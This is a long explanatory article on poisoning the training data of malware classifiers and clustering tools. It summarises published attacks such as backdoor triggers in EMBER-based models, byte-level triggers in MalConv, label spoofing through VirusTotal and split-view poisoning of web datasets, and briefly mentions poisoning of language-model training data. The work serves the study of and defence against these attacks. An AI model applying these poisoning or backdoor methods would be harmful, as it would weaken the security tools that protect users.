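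A simplified calculation shows why 100 messages can be enough. Suppose a colleague's surname occurs in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages, so 9% of the messages containing it are spam. After the filter trains on 100 attack messages that all contain the surname, that share rises to 105 of 155, or 68%. For a rarer word that occurs in 5 legitimate messages and no spam, the share rises from 0% to 95%. For a word as common as "the", which might occur in 4,000 messages of each kind, it rises only from 50% to 50.6%. The real filter smooths these proportions, but they move in the same direction.

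SpamBayes then combines the scores of the words in a message as if each were independent evidence. If the attack has raised the scores of dozens of words in a legitimate message, each of them makes the message look more like spam. The filter compares the combined score with two thresholds and files the message as legitimate, unsure or spam. The attacker benefits even if legitimate mail is only marked unsure, because the user still has to look for it.

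Huang and colleagues compared several word lists, including a spelling checker's dictionary and lists of 25,000 and 90,000 words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. A list that resembles the victim's own mail is more efficient because the attacker can leave out words the victim never receives. They also tested a targeted version, in which the attacker puts words from one particular message into the spam so that the filter will block that message. In 200 such attacks on an inbox of 5,000 messages, the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word of the target. They found both versions highly effective when the attacker's spam made up a small share of the training set.

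A message that contains a whole dictionary is extremely unusual, but SpamBayes cannot use that fact because each individual word is ordinary. A decision tree that could split on the number of different words in a message might put all the attack messages in their own leaf without changing other scores. EMBER's feature vectors include the number of functions a program imports, so a boosted-tree model could probably use this number to isolate malware that imported thousands of common functions.

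Security tools that, like SpamBayes, add up evidence have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues describe the correlated outlier attack by Newsome and other researchers on Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise worms that change form as they spread. One part of Polygraph scored features much as SpamBayes scores words. The attackers added irrelevant features to samples of the worm, and Polygraph then blocked harmless network traffic that had those features, which made it less usable in general. The samples really were malicious, so the attack needed no wrong labels. It is closer to Chistyakov and Andreev's claim than the spam attack is, although Polygraph dealt with network traffic rather than files.

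Another part of Polygraph looked for features that all samples of a worm shared and required every one of them for a match. Newsome's group attacked this part by including an irrelevant feature in all the early samples and dropping it from later ones. The learned signature still required the feature, so it no longer matched the worm. According to Severi and colleagues, this "red herring" attack was the first to suggest that an attacker may not need to control the labels.

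### Planting a trigger in Windows files

Severi and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements on a malware classifier. Their trigger was a set of features with fixed values, such as 8 of the 2,351 entries in EMBER's feature vector. They put the trigger into benign Windows files and trained the model on these files, correctly labelled as benign. They then put the same trigger into malware and measured how much of the malware the model still caught.

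In the main experiments, the attacker knew the model and all the training data and could change any feature, as long as each new value occurred somewhere in the benign training files. The experiments used EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files. The two models were EMBER's baseline of boosted trees, built with the LightGBM library, and EmberNN, a neural network with four layers. Before the attack, both classified about 99% of the test files correctly.

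To choose the features, Severi and colleagues used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides a model's score for a file into contributions from the individual features. A positive contribution pushes the score towards malware and a negative one towards benign. Adding up a feature's contributions over all the files, with the signs ignored, shows how much the model relies on it. They combined this with different ways of choosing values, which produced three kinds of trigger:

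- The rare-value trigger takes the most influential features and gives each one the value that occurs least often in the data.
- The popular-value trigger takes the same features and gives each one a value that is common but says little about whether a file is malicious.
- The blending trigger starts with a feature and value that are common among benign files and strongly suggest a benign file. It then looks only at the files that have this value, chooses the next feature and value from among them, and repeats the process.

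The popular-value trigger uses common values, but it chooses each one separately, and after three or four features no natural file has the whole combination. The same is true of the rare-value trigger. Both therefore create a cluster of files separate from all the natural ones, at least in the chosen features. With the blending trigger, hundreds or thousands of natural files share the combination even when it has 32 features.

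An attacker who adds a cluster of files to a nearly empty region can easily outnumber the natural files there. Suppose the region with the trigger contains 5 natural files, all malicious. After the attacker adds 6,000 benign files, 99.9% of the files there are benign, and a model that fits its training data will classify the region as benign. If the region contains 20,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files, the same 6,000 files only raise the benign share from 33% to 44%. It also helps the attacker if benign files already dominate the region. The blending trigger uses such a region, so the attacker only has to strengthen a tendency that the model has learned from natural files.

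The table shows the results when 6,000 of the training files, or 1%, carried the trigger. Each figure is the percentage of marked malware that the model still caught, averaged over five runs, so a low figure means a successful attack.

| Model and trigger size | Rare values | Popular values | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, 4 features | 30.9 | 40.3 | 54.3 |
| LightGBM, 8 features | 14.9 | 2.8 | 23.7 |
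| LightGBM, 16 features | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| EmberNN, 16 features | 33.5 | 36.8 | 11.1 |
| EmberNN, 32 features | 12.1 | 20.4 | 5.1 |
| EmberNN, 128 features | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

With 4 or 8 features, the boosted trees were more vulnerable to the strange triggers, but with 16 features the difference nearly disappeared. At a poisoning rate of 0.25%, or 1,500 files, the blending trigger with 16 features was the most effective of the three. LightGBM caught 0.8% of the malware marked with it, compared with 2.5% for popular values and 4.3% for rare ones. The neural network was more vulnerable to the blending trigger at every trigger size in the table. An attacker who can change enough features therefore doesn't need a strange file to plant a backdoor.

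More poison made these attacks stronger against LightGBM but weaker against EmberNN, a neural network. With LightGBM and an 8-feature popular-value trigger, detection of marked malware fell from 31% at a poisoning rate of 0.25% to 10% at 0.5%, 2.8% at 1% and 0.04% at 2%. With EmberNN and a 16-feature trigger of the same kind, detection rose from 21% at 0.5% to 37% at 1% and 54% at 2%. The rare-value trigger showed the same reversal.

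Severi and colleagues don't explain the reversal. A network trained on a few poisoned files may learn a crude rule that the trigger means benign, while one trained on thousands may learn the other features those files share, including the ordinary benign features that the attacker left alone. Malware with the trigger would then no longer match the learned pattern. Yang and colleagues saw their drift-detection network separate poisoned files in a similar way as the number of files grew. If this explanation is right, a network can treat a large cluster of strange files as an exception more easily than a small one.

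The amount of poison made little difference to the blending attack on EmberNN. With 16 features, detection was 11.7% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 10.6% at 2%, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from poisoning. Giving a malicious file 16 values that strongly suggest it is benign could lower its score even in a clean network, which would be ordinary evasion. Severi and colleagues measured detection only on malware that the clean model had recognised, so the baseline was 100%. If they selected this malware before adding the trigger, the figures for the network include some evasion. Poisoning clearly mattered for LightGBM, because detection fell as the amount of poison increased.

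### Did the rest of the model get worse?

For black swan files, the more important measurement is accuracy on clean files, which Severi and colleagues wanted to keep unchanged. After poisoning, LightGBM classified between 98.58% and 98.64% of the clean test files correctly, depending on the trigger and the poisoning rate, compared with 98.6% for the clean model (calculated from its error rates). EmberNN's accuracy was 99.11% before the attack and between 99.05% and 99.13% after it. Even when the strange cluster contained 12,000 files, both models learned it without any clear loss of accuracy elsewhere.

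The result for EmberNN is especially informative because the strange files had large losses. The clean network misclassified almost all benign files that carried a rare-value or popular-value trigger. Correctly labelled outliers like these should change the parameters most. Training on them changed how the network classified files with the trigger but had almost no effect on other files.

False alarms increased a little. The clean LightGBM model flagged 1.12% of benign test files, and the poisoned versions flagged between 1.13% and 1.21%. In a test set with 100,000 benign files, the largest increase is about 90 more false alarms. EmberNN's rate rose more, from 0.67% to between 0.70% and 0.87%, but ordinary variation between training runs may account for much of the difference. If the poison were causing the false alarms, more of it should have caused more of them. Instead, the highest rate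 came from one of the smaller poisoned batches, 3,000 files, and batches of 12,000 usually produced lower rates than batches of 3,000.

These tests also used a lenient threshold. Anderson and Roth's stricter threshold gives just under 100 false alarms, so another 90 would nearly double the total. The published averages don't show whether the poison would have added 90, 9 or none at that threshold, because the order of the highest-scoring benign files can change without affecting overall accuracy.

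Severi and colleagues' files were also less strange than they could have been. They differed from ordinary benign files in at most 16 entries for LightGBM and 128 for EmberNN, so most of each feature vector remained normal, and each changed value came from a real benign file. Severi and colleagues chose features to create a backdoor, and an attacker trying to cause general damage would probably choose others. The results are good evidence that a model can absorb a large, strange and correctly labelled cluster, but some other cluster might be harder to absorb.

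A direct test would be fairly easy to run on EMBER. Researchers would add correctly labelled files that are strange at the 0.1% level, retrain the model and measure its errors on ordinary files at a strict threshold. They would compare this model with one given the same number of extra ordinary files, because any extra training data can change a model. They would need to test both randomly chosen strange files and strange files chosen for the damage they do.

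### When the files still have to work

An attacker who modifies real programs cannot set every feature freely. Most of EMBER's features are hashed, so it is very difficult to give them chosen values, and many others depend on one another. Severi and colleagues excluded these, which left 17 features they could change in working programs. With triggers limited to these features and a poisoning rate of 1%, LightGBM still detected 56% of malware with the popular-value trigger, 59% with the rare-value trigger and 83% with the blending trigger. EmberNN detected 41% with the rare-value trigger and 85% with the blending trigger.

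Strangeness therefore matters more when the attacker has few features to work with. A trigger that blends in has to use values that benign files commonly share, and 17 features offer fewer such combinations. An attacker who needs a strong effect may have to accept files that stand out or supply more poisoned files. Severi and colleagues report that raising the poisoning rate to 2% made the restricted attack on LightGBM about as effective as the unrestricted attack at 1%.

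They also tried the blending trigger on PDF documents and Android apps. The PDF set contained 10,000 documents, half of them malicious, with 135 features each. The classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, a 30-feature trigger reduced detection of marked malware to 21% on average, but at lower rates the results varied widely between runs. For the Android apps, they computed the trigger on a surrogate model. A poisoning rate of 2% reduced a linear SVM's detection of marked malware to 43%, while its accuracy on clean files changed by no more than 0.03 percentage points.

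### Networks that read raw bytes

Some malware classifiers learn their own features from a program's bytes instead of using a hand-designed feature vector. In 2023, D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues attacked two neural networks of this type, MalConv and AvastNet, in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*. They first trained both networks on 500,000 files, half of them malware from 2015 to 2017. They then updated the networks with about 64,000 more files, including malware from 2018, and put the poison into this update.

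The simplest trigger was a random sequence of 175 or 2,000 bytes added to the end of benign files, which kept their correct label. MalConv barely learned it. The attack worked best with the longer sequence and a poisoning rate of 30%, but even then MalConv missed only 8.5% of the 4,000 malware samples carrying the trigger. A MalConv updated on clean data missed about 4% of the same samples without the trigger.

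AvastNet was easier to attack, but not reliably. With the short sequence and a poisoning rate of 30%, it missed almost 32% of the marked malware. With the long sequence, it missed 39% at a rate of only 5%, and higher rates did not increase that share. Byte sequences at the end of a file can therefore work on some networks, though D'Onghia and colleagues consider the poisoning rates unrealistic.

The networks were able to learn these sequences. When D'Onghia and colleagues put the 175-byte trigger into malicious files and labelled them benign, again at a rate of 30%, AvastNet missed 90% of the marked malware and MalConv 91%. This attack was less subtle, since accuracy on clean files fell by 4.4 percentage points for AvastNet and 7.4 for MalConv. With wrong labels, only the trigger distinguishes the poisoned files from other malware, so the network has to use it to fit the labels. The network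 can usually classify a correctly labelled benign file without the trigger. The loss on such a file is then low, so training gives the extra bytes little weight.

D'Onghia and colleagues suggest another reason for the failure. Both networks contain pooling layers, which keep only the strongest responses to a pattern. Random bytes may produce responses too weak to pass through these layers to the rest of the network. The file would then look nearly normal in the features that determine the verdict, even though its byte sequence is strange.

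Their second attack avoided this problem by putting the trigger in MalConv's internal features. They selected a few features from the pooling layer and aimed for values higher than the average in both malicious and benign files, so that the pooling step would keep them. Different byte sequences could produce these values in different files. Attackers with full knowledge of the network got all 4,000 marked malware samples through at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which D'Onghia and colleagues count as 32 poisoned files. Attackers who did not know the network's weights got at most 38% of the marked malware through.

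They preferred benign files that the existing network wrongly flagged as malware, assuming that the vendor would later label them correctly. Such files have a higher loss and so more influence. Files that the network already classified correctly also worked, but the attack needed slightly more of them to succeed every time.

These results fit what Koh and Liang found with photographs, where a tiny change to the pixels produced a large change in the network's last layer. A vendor that measures strangeness in the raw bytes could flag the random sequences, but these did little to MalConv. The successful attack changed the values of a few internal features, which a measure based on the bytes might miss.

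### Files that join groups together

Chistyakov and Andreev's claim also covers unsupervised learning, which antivirus researchers use to sort malware into families. This helps them recognise new variants and write signatures for them. One common method, single-linkage clustering, starts with each file in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the distance between their closest members. Merging stops when no two groups are closer than a chosen cutoff.

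The six values from the earlier example show how an added file can change the groups. If the cutoff is 1.5, the values 1, 2 and 3 form one group and 5, 6 and 7 form another, because the gap between 3 and 5 is 2. A new file at 4 is 1 away from each group, so the algorithm merges all seven files into one group. A new file at 100 is much more unusual, but it is too far from the others to join them, so it forms its own group and leaves the original two unchanged.

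In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014), Biggio, Rieck and colleagues tested this idea on Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by behaviour. Malheur uses records of the system calls each program makes when run in an isolated environment. In the configuration they used, each entry of the feature vector shows whether a certain kind of event occurred, and the tool scales every vector to the same length. The older of their two datasets contained only 85 kinds of event, and the newer one contained 78.

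The older dataset contained 3,131 malware samples collected up to August 2009. Biggio and colleagues used half of them to set the cutoff and the other half to test the attack. They looked for the closest pairs of groups and tried to place a new sample halfway between the two groups in a pair. Each poisoned sample was real malware with added behaviour, since analysts would probably discard a program that did nothing malicious. The attack could add events to a sample's record but not remove any.

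The best version of the attack, which needed no wrong labels, reduced 40 groups to 5 at a poisoning rate of 2%. With half of the dataset under attack, this took roughly 30 samples. At 5%, only one group remained, so the tool no longer distinguished between families.

Biggio and colleagues also tested samples that resemble black swans. They copied random malware from the dataset and added a random number of events to each copy. Like the file at 100, each of these samples was too far from the existing groups and formed its own, and neither their measure of disruption nor their measure of clustering quality changed. When they generated several random samples at each step and kept the most damaging one, the attack was only slightly more effective. In this tool, strange samples were harmless unless they fell into a gap between two groups.

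The attack was weaker on the second dataset, which had 657 samples from five malware families that were common in 2013. It could not merge everything into one group, because eventually the best available samples lay too far from the groups they were supposed to connect. Biggio and colleagues think the smaller number of features may have left fewer ways to construct a suitable sample. Their measure of disruption still reached 250 for the 329 samples under attack. The formula they give for this measure takes the square root of the number of changed entries in a table of all pairs. If they plotted it that way, 250 means that about 58% of the pairs had changed, although they interpret it as 250 changed pairs.

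The attacker in these experiments knew the data, the features and the cutoff. Biggio and colleagues also switched off Malheur's use of prototypes, a small set of samples that stands in for the full dataset to speed up the analysis. With prototypes, the tool first groups samples by a stricter rule, complete linkage, which defines the distance between two groups as the distance between their farthest members. In the example with six values, that distance is 6, and adding a file at 4 doesn't reduce it. The attack would need considerable changes to work with prototypes, and Biggio and colleagues left those changes for later research.

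### Unlabelled data and extreme values

Other unsupervised methods are sensitive to extreme values, especially those that rely on variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If 100 values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, adding a value of 100 raises the variance to about 99. Single-linkage clustering would put that value in its own group, but a method that looks for the directions in which the data vary most could treat it as the most important feature of the dataset.

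Huang and colleagues attacked a detector of unusual network traffic. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in the training data, to learn what normal traffic looks like, and it flagged traffic that didn't fit. To prepare for a later flood of one route through the network, the attacker added traffic of varying volume along that route while the detector was learning. This increased the route's variance, so the detector began to treat large swings there as normal and became less likely to flag the flood.

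Adding the extra traffic gradually also worked. In another version, the attacker began with a small amount and increased it by 1% to 15% each week, while the operator regularly retrained the detector on recent traffic. At weekly increases of 5% or 15%, the detector missed significantly more floods within a few weeks. Smaller increases took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

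## How outsiders get files into training data

In most of the experiments above, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. A real outsider has to rely on the developer to collect the files, so the attack depends on where the developer gets its data. Some developers use a frozen dataset, which its makers publish once and don't update. Others download the files themselves, using a list of web addresses or hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file changes the hash. Security companies also use live threat feeds.

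| Source | Who can add or change files, and when | Who assigns the label |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen dataset, such as EMBER or EMBER2024 | Anyone who can submit files to the places it draws on, until collection ends | The makers, usually from antivirus verdicts |
| List of web addresses | Whoever controls an address, until the developer downloads from it | The makers, when they compile the list |
| List of hashes | Anyone who can submit files to the places it draws on, until the makers compile the list | The makers, or the developer if it looks up the verdicts again |
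| Threat feed, such as VirusTotal | Anyone who can submit files, at any time | The developer, from antivirus verdicts that may later change |

### Frozen datasets

EMBER contains features rather than programs, in separate editions for files from 2017 and 2018. Once a developer has downloaded an edition, outsiders can't add anything to it. An attacker could break into the server that hosts the dataset and replace it, but poisoning through an open channel doesn't require a break-in.

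The files, however, came from outside. EMBER2024 covers files from September 2023 to December 2024, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, and its labels depend on VirusTotal's verdicts. An attacker who wanted a file in that dataset had to get it onto VirusTotal within those sixteen months, and even then the dataset's makers might not have picked it.

RawMal-TF, a public collection of Windows malware, draws on the online repositories VirusShare, vx-underground and MalwareBazaar. For one part, software called ClarAVy worked out each file's type, such as trojan or spyware, from antivirus verdicts. For the other part, the makers took the malware family from the file's name in the archive, so the label's reliability depends on whoever named the file.

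A file submitted to a feed may not end up in a dataset. If the dataset's makers sample the feed at random, an attacker's expected share of the dataset is the same as their share of the feed. If the makers kept one file in 50, the attacker would have to submit 150,000 files to supply 3,000, which is 0.5% of EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files.

Other ways of selecting files can make this easier. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) used 20,329 malicious Android apps from 196 families, with 100 to 114 apps from each. In such a collection, a family with 100 known members contributes about as many apps as one with 100,000. If antivirus products classed 100 of an attacker's odd files as a new family, those files could make up 0.5% of the malware. RawMal-TF includes only families and types with at least 1,000 files, which makes this harder for the attacker but also leaves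 out rare malware.

The labelling rules probably keep out some strange files too, although nobody designed them to. If scanners disagree about an unusual program, it may get neither label. For instance, the first EMBER dataset's rule would leave out a harmless Go program that two products flag by mistake. A black swan file is most likely to enter the training data if no product flags it or nearly all of them do.

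Outsiders cannot add files to a frozen dataset after its release. Before the release, they can easily submit files, but supplying a large enough share of the dataset is harder. For frozen datasets, this makes Chistyakov and Andreev's claim that third parties can easily poison public datasets at best partly right, and they give no example of anyone doing it with correct labels. Even EMBER2024, with 3.2 million files, is far smaller than the training sets vendors need, and a vendor that used only frozen datasets would also miss new malware. Live feeds are therefore probably the more important route into commercial products.

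### When developers download the files again

When a dataset is published as a list of web addresses rather than as a frozen copy, the contents of an address can change after the makers have checked it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in ten image datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Three of the datasets paired celebrities' faces with their names, and seven paired pictures with captions from web pages. The makers had published the addresses and the names or captions, but not the pictures.

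Some of these addresses were on domains that had expired. Anyone who buys such a domain can serve a different picture to everyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different data. Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that nobody can guarantee that a website will provide the same content six months later.

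At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each of the ten datasets for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. Even a new dataset could be vulnerable, because domains can expire while the images are still being collected. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that Carlini and colleagues could have bought for less than $1,000.

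The attack only works if people still download the datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each dataset and recorded the requests, but returned an error message instead of an image. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, with at least one from each domain, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months, all of which an attacker could have poisoned.

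They then tested the effect by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model that matches pictures to text. In 60% of their attempts, the model classified a chosen image as the attacker wanted. In a similar test, more than 90% of attempts made a safety filter reject a harmless picture. The attacker can't change the captions, but swapping the picture can make a correct caption wrong. These results are therefore weak evidence about black swan files, which are correctly labelled.

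Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they looked for domains that had changed owner and begun to serve different pictures. They found only one, which a company that buys expired domains was using to show advertisements. They also found nothing malicious among the few thousand domains they examined in LAION-400M.

The makers of six of the datasets have since published a hash for each image, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. Three similar datasets released in 2023 still had no hashes. The check also rejects images that have been changed harmlessly, such as by resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in the dataset above, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. A strict check would discard about 62% of the images still online.

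Malware researchers are in a better position here, because they often share hashes instead of web addresses. For legal reasons, Lan and colleagues couldn't get the apps in their study directly from the researchers who first collected them, so they received a list of hashes and downloaded the matching files from VirusTotal. If a developer checks each file against a modern hash such as SHA-256, an attacker can't substitute a different file. With the older MD5, an attacker can prepare two different files with the same hash in advance. The verdicts on a file can still change, so a developer who looks them up again may get different labels for the same files.

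Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes complete copies of its articles on a regular schedule. An attacker could edit an article just before Wikipedia copies it, and the edit would stay in that copy even if a volunteer soon removed it. They could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when Wikipedia would copy an article, and about 32% of the corrections they studied took more than an hour. They made no edits, but estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in the English edition. This estimate ignores limits on editing and bans on accounts.

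One defence they propose is to wait before including new content, so that volunteers have time to correct it. The delay before EMBER2024's makers settled their labels works similarly. That delay helps against wrong labels, but it doesn't remove a black swan file, because the file's label was right from the start.

More recent work has looked at the text used to train language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), on Russian propaganda in training data, cites an October 2025 study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a language model's answers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that earlier research mostly used established sources such as Wikipedia, which are not typical of the huge and varied data that language models learn from. Vectra AI, a security vendor, reports in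 its guide *Data poisoning* that government agencies from several allied countries warned about split-view poisoning in May 2025. None of these findings measures how easily an attacker could poison a malware dataset.

### VirusTotal as a live channel

A threat feed such as VirusTotal accepts files continuously, so if a developer doesn't collect an attacker's files this month, the attacker can submit more before the next round of training.

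The experiments by Lan and colleagues show how many files one group can submit. As a control, they unpacked 20,284 benign Android apps, reassembled them without adding anything harmful, and uploaded them all to the platform. No antivirus product flagged any of them, so all the altered files had correct verdicts. They equal about 3% of EMBER's labelled training set in number, although these were Android apps and there is no reason to think they were strange. The researchers didn't trace whether any developer later trained on them.

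Researchers also upload unusual files to VirusTotal without meaning any harm, so a developer who finds a batch of odd files in a feed can't assume that an attacker made them. For *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, two researchers used automated tools to modify tens of thousands of malicious programs so that they would evade a classifier. They uploaded some of the results to VirusTotal over several days because the service limits daily requests. Lan and colleagues say that people in the field generally tolerate uploads of artificial malware for research.

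Developers often get benign training files from app stores and software collections whose operators check submissions. Lan and colleagues give the examples of Google Play for Android apps and Chocolatey, a moderated package collection, for Windows programs. These checks make it harder to pass off malware as harmless software, but they may do little against a black swan file that really is harmless, because moderators look for dangerous programs, not unusual ones.

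Chistyakov and Andreev give one example of tampering with a feed, in which wrongly labelled clean files set off false alarms around the world, citing 2013 conference slides by Batchelder and Jia. They say Kaspersky defends itself by checking the labels on files from outside feeds against its own databases and by combining several models with the judgement of human analysts. These checks could catch a clean file that another company had called malicious, but a black swan file, which is correctly labelled, would pass them.

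### Making antivirus products give the wrong label

Lan and colleagues tested a modern version of this attack, which they call label spoofing. They altered benign Android apps so that antivirus products would recognise a piece of known malware in them, without changing how the apps behaved. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, with a note saying they were part of a research project. Antivirus products flagged all 160 as malicious, with an average of 13 of the 62 products flagging each app. VirusTotal later deleted the apps at the researchers' request.

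The labelling rule determines whether such an app enters a dataset as malware. With 13 detections, it would be labelled neither malicious nor benign under the first EMBER dataset's rule. It could count as malware in EMBER2024, which also covers Android apps, if at least five of the products that flagged it were unrelated and did not correct their verdicts before the later check.

The alteration didn't change the features that three common extractors take from an app, so the training algorithm received each of these apps as an ordinary benign app with the label "malicious". A black swan file instead has unusual features and a correct label.

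Lan and colleagues then simulated the effect on classifiers by changing the labels in their own copy of the data. They had about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and used 80% for training. The Drebin extractor records features such as the permissions an app requests and the network addresses it contains. The other two extractors, MaMaDroid and MalScan, describe how parts of the program call one another. The table shows the percentage of malware each model caught at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 0.1% of benign apps. The last four columns give the poisoning rate.

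| Features and model | 0% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 60.1 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 23.4 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 71.8 |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9 | 43.3 | 14.7 | 7.9 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0 | 56.4 | 53.0 | 40.8 |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 56.2 |

With 1% poison, or 328 apps, only the neural network lost more than 4 percentage points, and its results had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across the ten runs even without poison. The damage is much clearer at higher rates, but these would be difficult to reach, since a rate of 20% would require the attacker to supply about 6,600 apps. The boosted trees, the same type of model as EMBER's baseline, were the least affected of the three Drebin models.

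Poisoning also causes more false alarms. Lan and colleagues set the boosted trees' threshold so that the model caught 95% of the malware at every poison level. The model then flagged 0.6% of benign apps without poison, 0.7% with 1% poison and 3.0% with 20% poison.

An attacker who wants false alarms for one app needs far less poison. Lan and colleagues made slightly different versions of TikTok's feature vector and labelled them malicious. Adding five of these, 0.015% of the training set, made the linear SVM and the boosted trees flag the real TikTok in every run at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of benign apps. The neural network flagged it in 80% of runs. The models detected malware about as well as before.

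A stricter threshold protected some models. When Lan and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 0.1% of benign apps, the SVM never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 poisoned versions in the training set. The boosted trees didn't flag it with five versions, but did in half of the runs with 50 and in every run with 500. The random forests were more vulnerable, flagging it in 80% to 90% of runs with five versions.

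### The same files with right and wrong labels

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* compares the effects of right and wrong labels most directly. The researchers trained boosted trees on EMBER features from RawMal-TF and added some of their modified malware. They varied how much they added and what share of it they labelled benign. They tested each model on other modified malware and measured the evasion rate, the share of these files that the model classified as benign.

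In the part of the collection sorted by family, the evasion rate was 26.1% without any poison. When modified malware labelled benign made up 0.5% of the training data, the rate rose to 92.8%. When the same amount of modified malware was labelled correctly, the rate fell below 26.1%, because the model had learned to recognise similar files.

The researchers also measured each model's performance on ordinary files using the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The score was 0.9960 both without poison and with 0.5% mislabelled files, so a developer who looked only at this score would not have noticed the attack. Making correctly labelled files 20% of the training data barely changed the score, to 0.9959, while the same share of mislabelled files lowered it to 0.9913.

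This is some of the closest available evidence on black swan files, and it goes against the claim that such files degrade a model. But the researchers chose the files because they evaded classifiers, and didn't measure how far the feature vectors lay from the rest of the training data. Other correctly labelled files might do more damage.

The data were also narrow, with only 17 malware families and many similar files in this part of RawMal-TF. The model caught just 27.5% of the malware in the more varied part, which is sorted by type. The evasion rate in that part was already 72.9% without poison, so it had less room to rise. Correct labels lowered the rate there too. The researchers ran the poisoning tests before they discovered that one of their tools had produced duplicates and unmodified files, but they expect this had little effect.

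For this attack to work outside the laboratory, the modified malware would have to get a benign label, which is harder than getting a malicious label for a harmless app. In both EMBER and EMBER2024, a single detection rules out a benign label, and most of the ten leading antivirus products in the study resisted the modified files well. Such mistakes do happen, though, and every product at first passed 6,315 malicious files in EMBER2024.

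## Keeping the training data private

Chistyakov and Andreev's first defence against black swan files is to keep the training data private. They argue that an attacker who doesn't know which samples a vendor trained on will find it harder to create out-of-distribution objects, which are files of a kind that is rare or absent in the training data. They write that Kaspersky generally collects its own training data and keeps it private, although it exports some types of analysed malware through feeds. Its behavioural models, which judge a program by what it does when it runs, learn from logs from an internal mechanism that outsiders can't access.

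Keeping the training data private makes some attacks harder. But the argument for it assumes that attackers need the training samples to make a strange file and can't get anything equally useful elsewhere, and neither assumption holds in general.

### What the samples tell an attacker

An attacker can make a strange file without seeing any of the vendor's data. In the six-file example, ordinary values run from 1 to 7, so a file with a value of a million would be strange even if the ordinary values were somewhat different. A Windows program that imports tens of thousands of functions would stand out in almost any collection.

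Doing harm usually takes more knowledge. In the clustering example, a file at 4 merged two groups because it fell in the gap between 3 and 5, while a file at 100 left them unchanged. With a cutoff of 1.5, only a file between 3.5 and 4.5 merges the groups. An attacker who sees the data can choose a value in that range, while one who knows only that ordinary values lie between 1 and 7, and picks one at random, has a one-in-six chance of landing in it. Likewise, a batch of Go malware may teach a model to flag Go programs in general if the vendor has few harmless ones, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it does.

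Attackers who have the training data can also work out what would pass a filter. If a developer discards every new file that is stranger than 99.9% of the training files, for example, these attackers can calculate that limit and stay just below it. Without the data, they have to either leave a wide margin, which may weaken the poison, or accept that the filter will catch some of their files. Keeping the data private therefore mainly hides where poison would do harm and how strange it can be without being noticed.

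Keeping the training data private doesn't help against damage that doesn't depend on where the other files lie in feature space. For example, if a developer refits a min-max scaler on data that includes one enormous value for a feature, the scaler squeezes all the other values of that feature into a narrow range.

### A proof that hidden samples can protect a model

In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) proved that hiding the training samples can help even if the attacker knows the training algorithm and the probability distribution that the samples come from. Their main case is LASSO, a kind of linear regression that selects the features that seem to matter and gives the rest a weight of exactly zero. The attacker adds a limited number of examples and succeeds if this changes which features LASSO selects.

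In any one sample, an irrelevant feature may happen to match the outcomes almost well enough for LASSO to select it, and a few added examples can then make LASSO select it. Which feature is vulnerable depends on chance, so an attacker who sees the sample can look for it, but one who knows only the distribution has to guess. If exactly one of 1,000 irrelevant features is vulnerable, the guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The theorem generalises this. For any number of added examples and any probabilities 0 < ε₁ < ε₂ < 1, there is a LASSO problem in which no attacker without the sample wins with probability above ε₁, but some attacker with the sample wins with probability at least ε₂.

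Deng and colleagues also tested attackers who see part of the data. With 300 artificial examples and 500,000 features, an attacker who saw none of the sample needed significantly more poison on average than one who saw all of it. In genetic data on 187 smokers, with 19,993 features, even an attacker who saw half of the examples couldn't find the most vulnerable feature. With a less noisy collection of handwritten digits, the amount of poison needed fell faster as the attacker saw more of the data.

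A malware vendor's data are probably more like the digits. Accidental matches are common when features far outnumber examples, but EMBER has 600,000 labelled training files and only 2,351 features. An attacker with another large sample from the same distribution would find mostly the same patterns in it.

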